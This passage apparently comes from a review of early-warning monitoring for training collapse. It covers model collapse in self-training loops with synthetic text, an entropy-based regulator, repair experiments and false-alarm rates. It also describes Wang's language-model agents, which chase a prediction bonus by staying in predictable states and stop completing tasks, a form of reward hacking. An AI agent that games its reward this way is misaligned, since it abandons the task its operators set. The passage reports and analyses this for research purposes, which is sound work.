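Medicine has had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm for sepsis, which is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than guessing, over those made before clinicians had begun to order tests or treatment.

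An evaluation of effective rank in self-training loops could go wrong in the same way if it included generations after the outputs had visibly failed. A very low rank in those generations could separate failed loops from healthy ones almost perfectly.

### Alarm rules fixed before the test

Fixing the alarm rule in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting it to fit the test runs, though it is a weaker safeguard than fixing the false-alarm rate. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, fixed the rule in advance for language-model agents learning household tasks in a text-based game. The agents earned a reward for completing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Many ended up staying where everything was predictable and completed no tasks.

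Wang traces the collapse to how the training method rescales rewards within each group of attempts, dividing by their standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails, their rewards may differ mainly in the bonus. Bonuses of 0 and 0.02 then become −1 and 1, just as bonuses of 0 and 2 would, so making the bonus smaller does not make it safer.

The alarm sounded only when entropy had fallen, prediction accuracy had reached 95%, and episodes lasted at least 95% of the maximum length. These conditions describe the agent's outputs and behaviour, not its hidden states. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to 14 others. It caught all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell permanently to almost zero, and gave a false alarm in one of the 11 healthy runs.

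Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 29% to 100% for the detection rate and 0.2% to 41% for the false-alarm rate. Wang did not score the rule on five runs that collapsed after the test date. Success also usually starts to fall well before it reaches zero, so the warning before the first visible decline is shorter than the warning before success reaches zero.

*What Broke & Why*, a 2026 practical guide to this kind of training, claims that most failed runs give 30 to 100 steps' notice. It calls entropy the most predictive signal and treats a steady slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of impending collapse. But in one of Wang's healthy runs, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%. An alarm based on entropy alone would have flagged this run, one of the better ones in the study, so the combination of conditions did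 matter.

Mullett's benchmark on stock markets and film recommendations required a false-alarm rate of 3% to 7%, and no detector qualified. None of the signals tested came from inside a neural network. The film data are more informative than the market data because they include 4,755 healthy cases. Of the 105 detector settings tried on the film data, the one closest to qualifying gave an alarm in 1.4% of healthy cases and 11% of failing ones. Its false-alarm rate was below the required range, so a looser threshold might have qualified. On the market data, the closest detector that gave any alarms did so in 13% of healthy periods but only 6% of periods before a crash. The benchmark therefore gives little support to the detectors it tested, but it does not show that early warning is impossible.

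### Is early repair easier?

A warning is useful only if acting on it leads to a better result than waiting. Zhang tested this in the TinyStories loop by taking checkpoints from four generations and training each on a mixture of real and synthetic text. Light repair used 0.5% real text for 400 steps, medium repair 2% for 800 steps, and heavy repair 10% for 1,600 steps, the length of a normal generation. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text after each repair.

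| Checkpoint | Light repair | Medium repair | Heavy repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

Light repair helped the later checkpoints much less, while heavy repair brought all four to a similar level. Delay therefore mattered mainly when little real text was available. If the batches were the same size, heavy repair used 80 times as much real text as light repair. It also trained for four times as long, so the experiment can't separate the effects of more real text and more training.

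Zhang concludes that models become harder to repair before the damage is visible. The table does not clearly support this, because generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 at every level of repair. The large drop in recovery came between generations 4 and 6, and perplexity typically crossed Zhang's threshold for visible collapse at generation 6. Later checkpoints probably also started from a higher perplexity, so their worse final scores don't show that they learned more slowly.

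All four checkpoints came from one training run, which is a serious limitation. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. It studies world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen in an agent's environment. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, and validation loss generally kept improving as they did. An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation from one run, but that correlation did not hold in others.

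In Wang's agents, repair failed once a model had collapsed. One model resumed training without the harmful rescaling 70 steps after its success rate first hit zero, and it scored 0% at all 11 checks over the next 50 steps. Phasing out the prediction bonus early, while the agent was still improving, prevented collapse, but phasing it out slowly did not. The run with the early phase-out ended with a success rate of 40%, compared with 1% when the bonus stayed and 49.5% when training never included it.

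Timing mattered in these runs, but the early withdrawal followed a preset schedule rather than an alarm. Removing the rescaling from the start worked even better, with a 52% success rate. When the cause of a collapse is known, avoiding that cause may work better than monitoring for warning signs.

### A warning signal or less synthetic data?

Zhang also built a regulator that adjusts the loop automatically. Before each generation, it reduces the planned share of synthetic text according to a multiplier:

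multiplier = (latest entropy / starting entropy)²,

with a minimum of 0.2 and a maximum of 1. If entropy has fallen to 70% of its starting value, the multiplier is 0.49, so a planned synthetic share of 100% becomes about 49%. Because entropy is an output-side signal, this is not a test of acting on hidden states.

The regulator prevented collapse in all five TinyStories runs. Zhang compared it with three other ways of limiting synthetic text. One used the regulator's multipliers in a random order, so they no longer followed the entropy, and the other two kept the synthetic share constant. The ranges show the variation between runs.

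| Method | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 89% | about 189 million |
| Regulator | 27% | 11.91 ± 0.10 |
| Shuffled multipliers | 29% | 11.56 ± 1.13 |
| Constant share of 27% | 27% | 10.94 ± 0.21 |
| Constant share of 50% | 50% | 13.72 ± 0.09 |

The shuffled schedule did about as well as the regulator, though its results varied more. The constant synthetic share of 27% did better than the regulator. All the methods that cut the synthetic share prevented collapse, and those averaging near 27% all ended with lower perplexity than the one at 50%. The simplest explanation is that the regulator helped by reducing the amount of synthetic text, and that following the entropy added little or nothing.

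Theoretical work supports this. Xie and Hu write that synthetic data stays safe if its share in each round is below a limit that depends on the task. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports proofs that mixing in clean data, which requires no warning signal, reduces collapse in linear models, kernel methods and several other families besides the Gaussian loops.

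Zhang objects that the 27% share came from the regulator's own average, so an operator starting a new loop would not know to use it. This is a reasonable defence of adaptive control, but the constant share of 50% also prevented collapse, and an operator could choose it without that knowledge. With the 50% share, final perplexity was about 15% higher than with the regulator, but the loop used much less real text.

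The regulator also needs real text. When it cuts the synthetic share to 27%, the remaining 73% has to come from the original stories, although Zhang presents the regulator as a way to limit collapse without continued access to real data, apart from the anchor set. It would be of little use to an operator who had run out of human text.

It is also unclear whether the entropy signal helped with GPT-2. The run with the regulator ended with a perplexity of 21.0, better than both the uncorrected run and the run with 10% real data. However, the regulator's multiplier settled at about 0.5, so its run used far more real text than the 10% run, and no run used a constant share at that level for comparison.

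Zhang argues that a regulator would be most useful when conditions change, for example if the quality of the synthetic text drops partway through a loop. None of the experiments tests this. A suitable test would mix loops that tolerate a large share of synthetic text with loops that do not, and the operator would not know which is which. A useful regulator would use more synthetic text in the loops that tolerate it and less in the others.

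Each regulated run would also need a partner that matches its share of synthetic text in each generation but starts from a different random seed or data sample. Only the regulated run's shares would depend on its own signal. If the regulated runs did better than their partners, that would be evidence that acting on the signal helps. Repeating the experiment with effective rank in place of entropy would show whether hidden states give a better signal.
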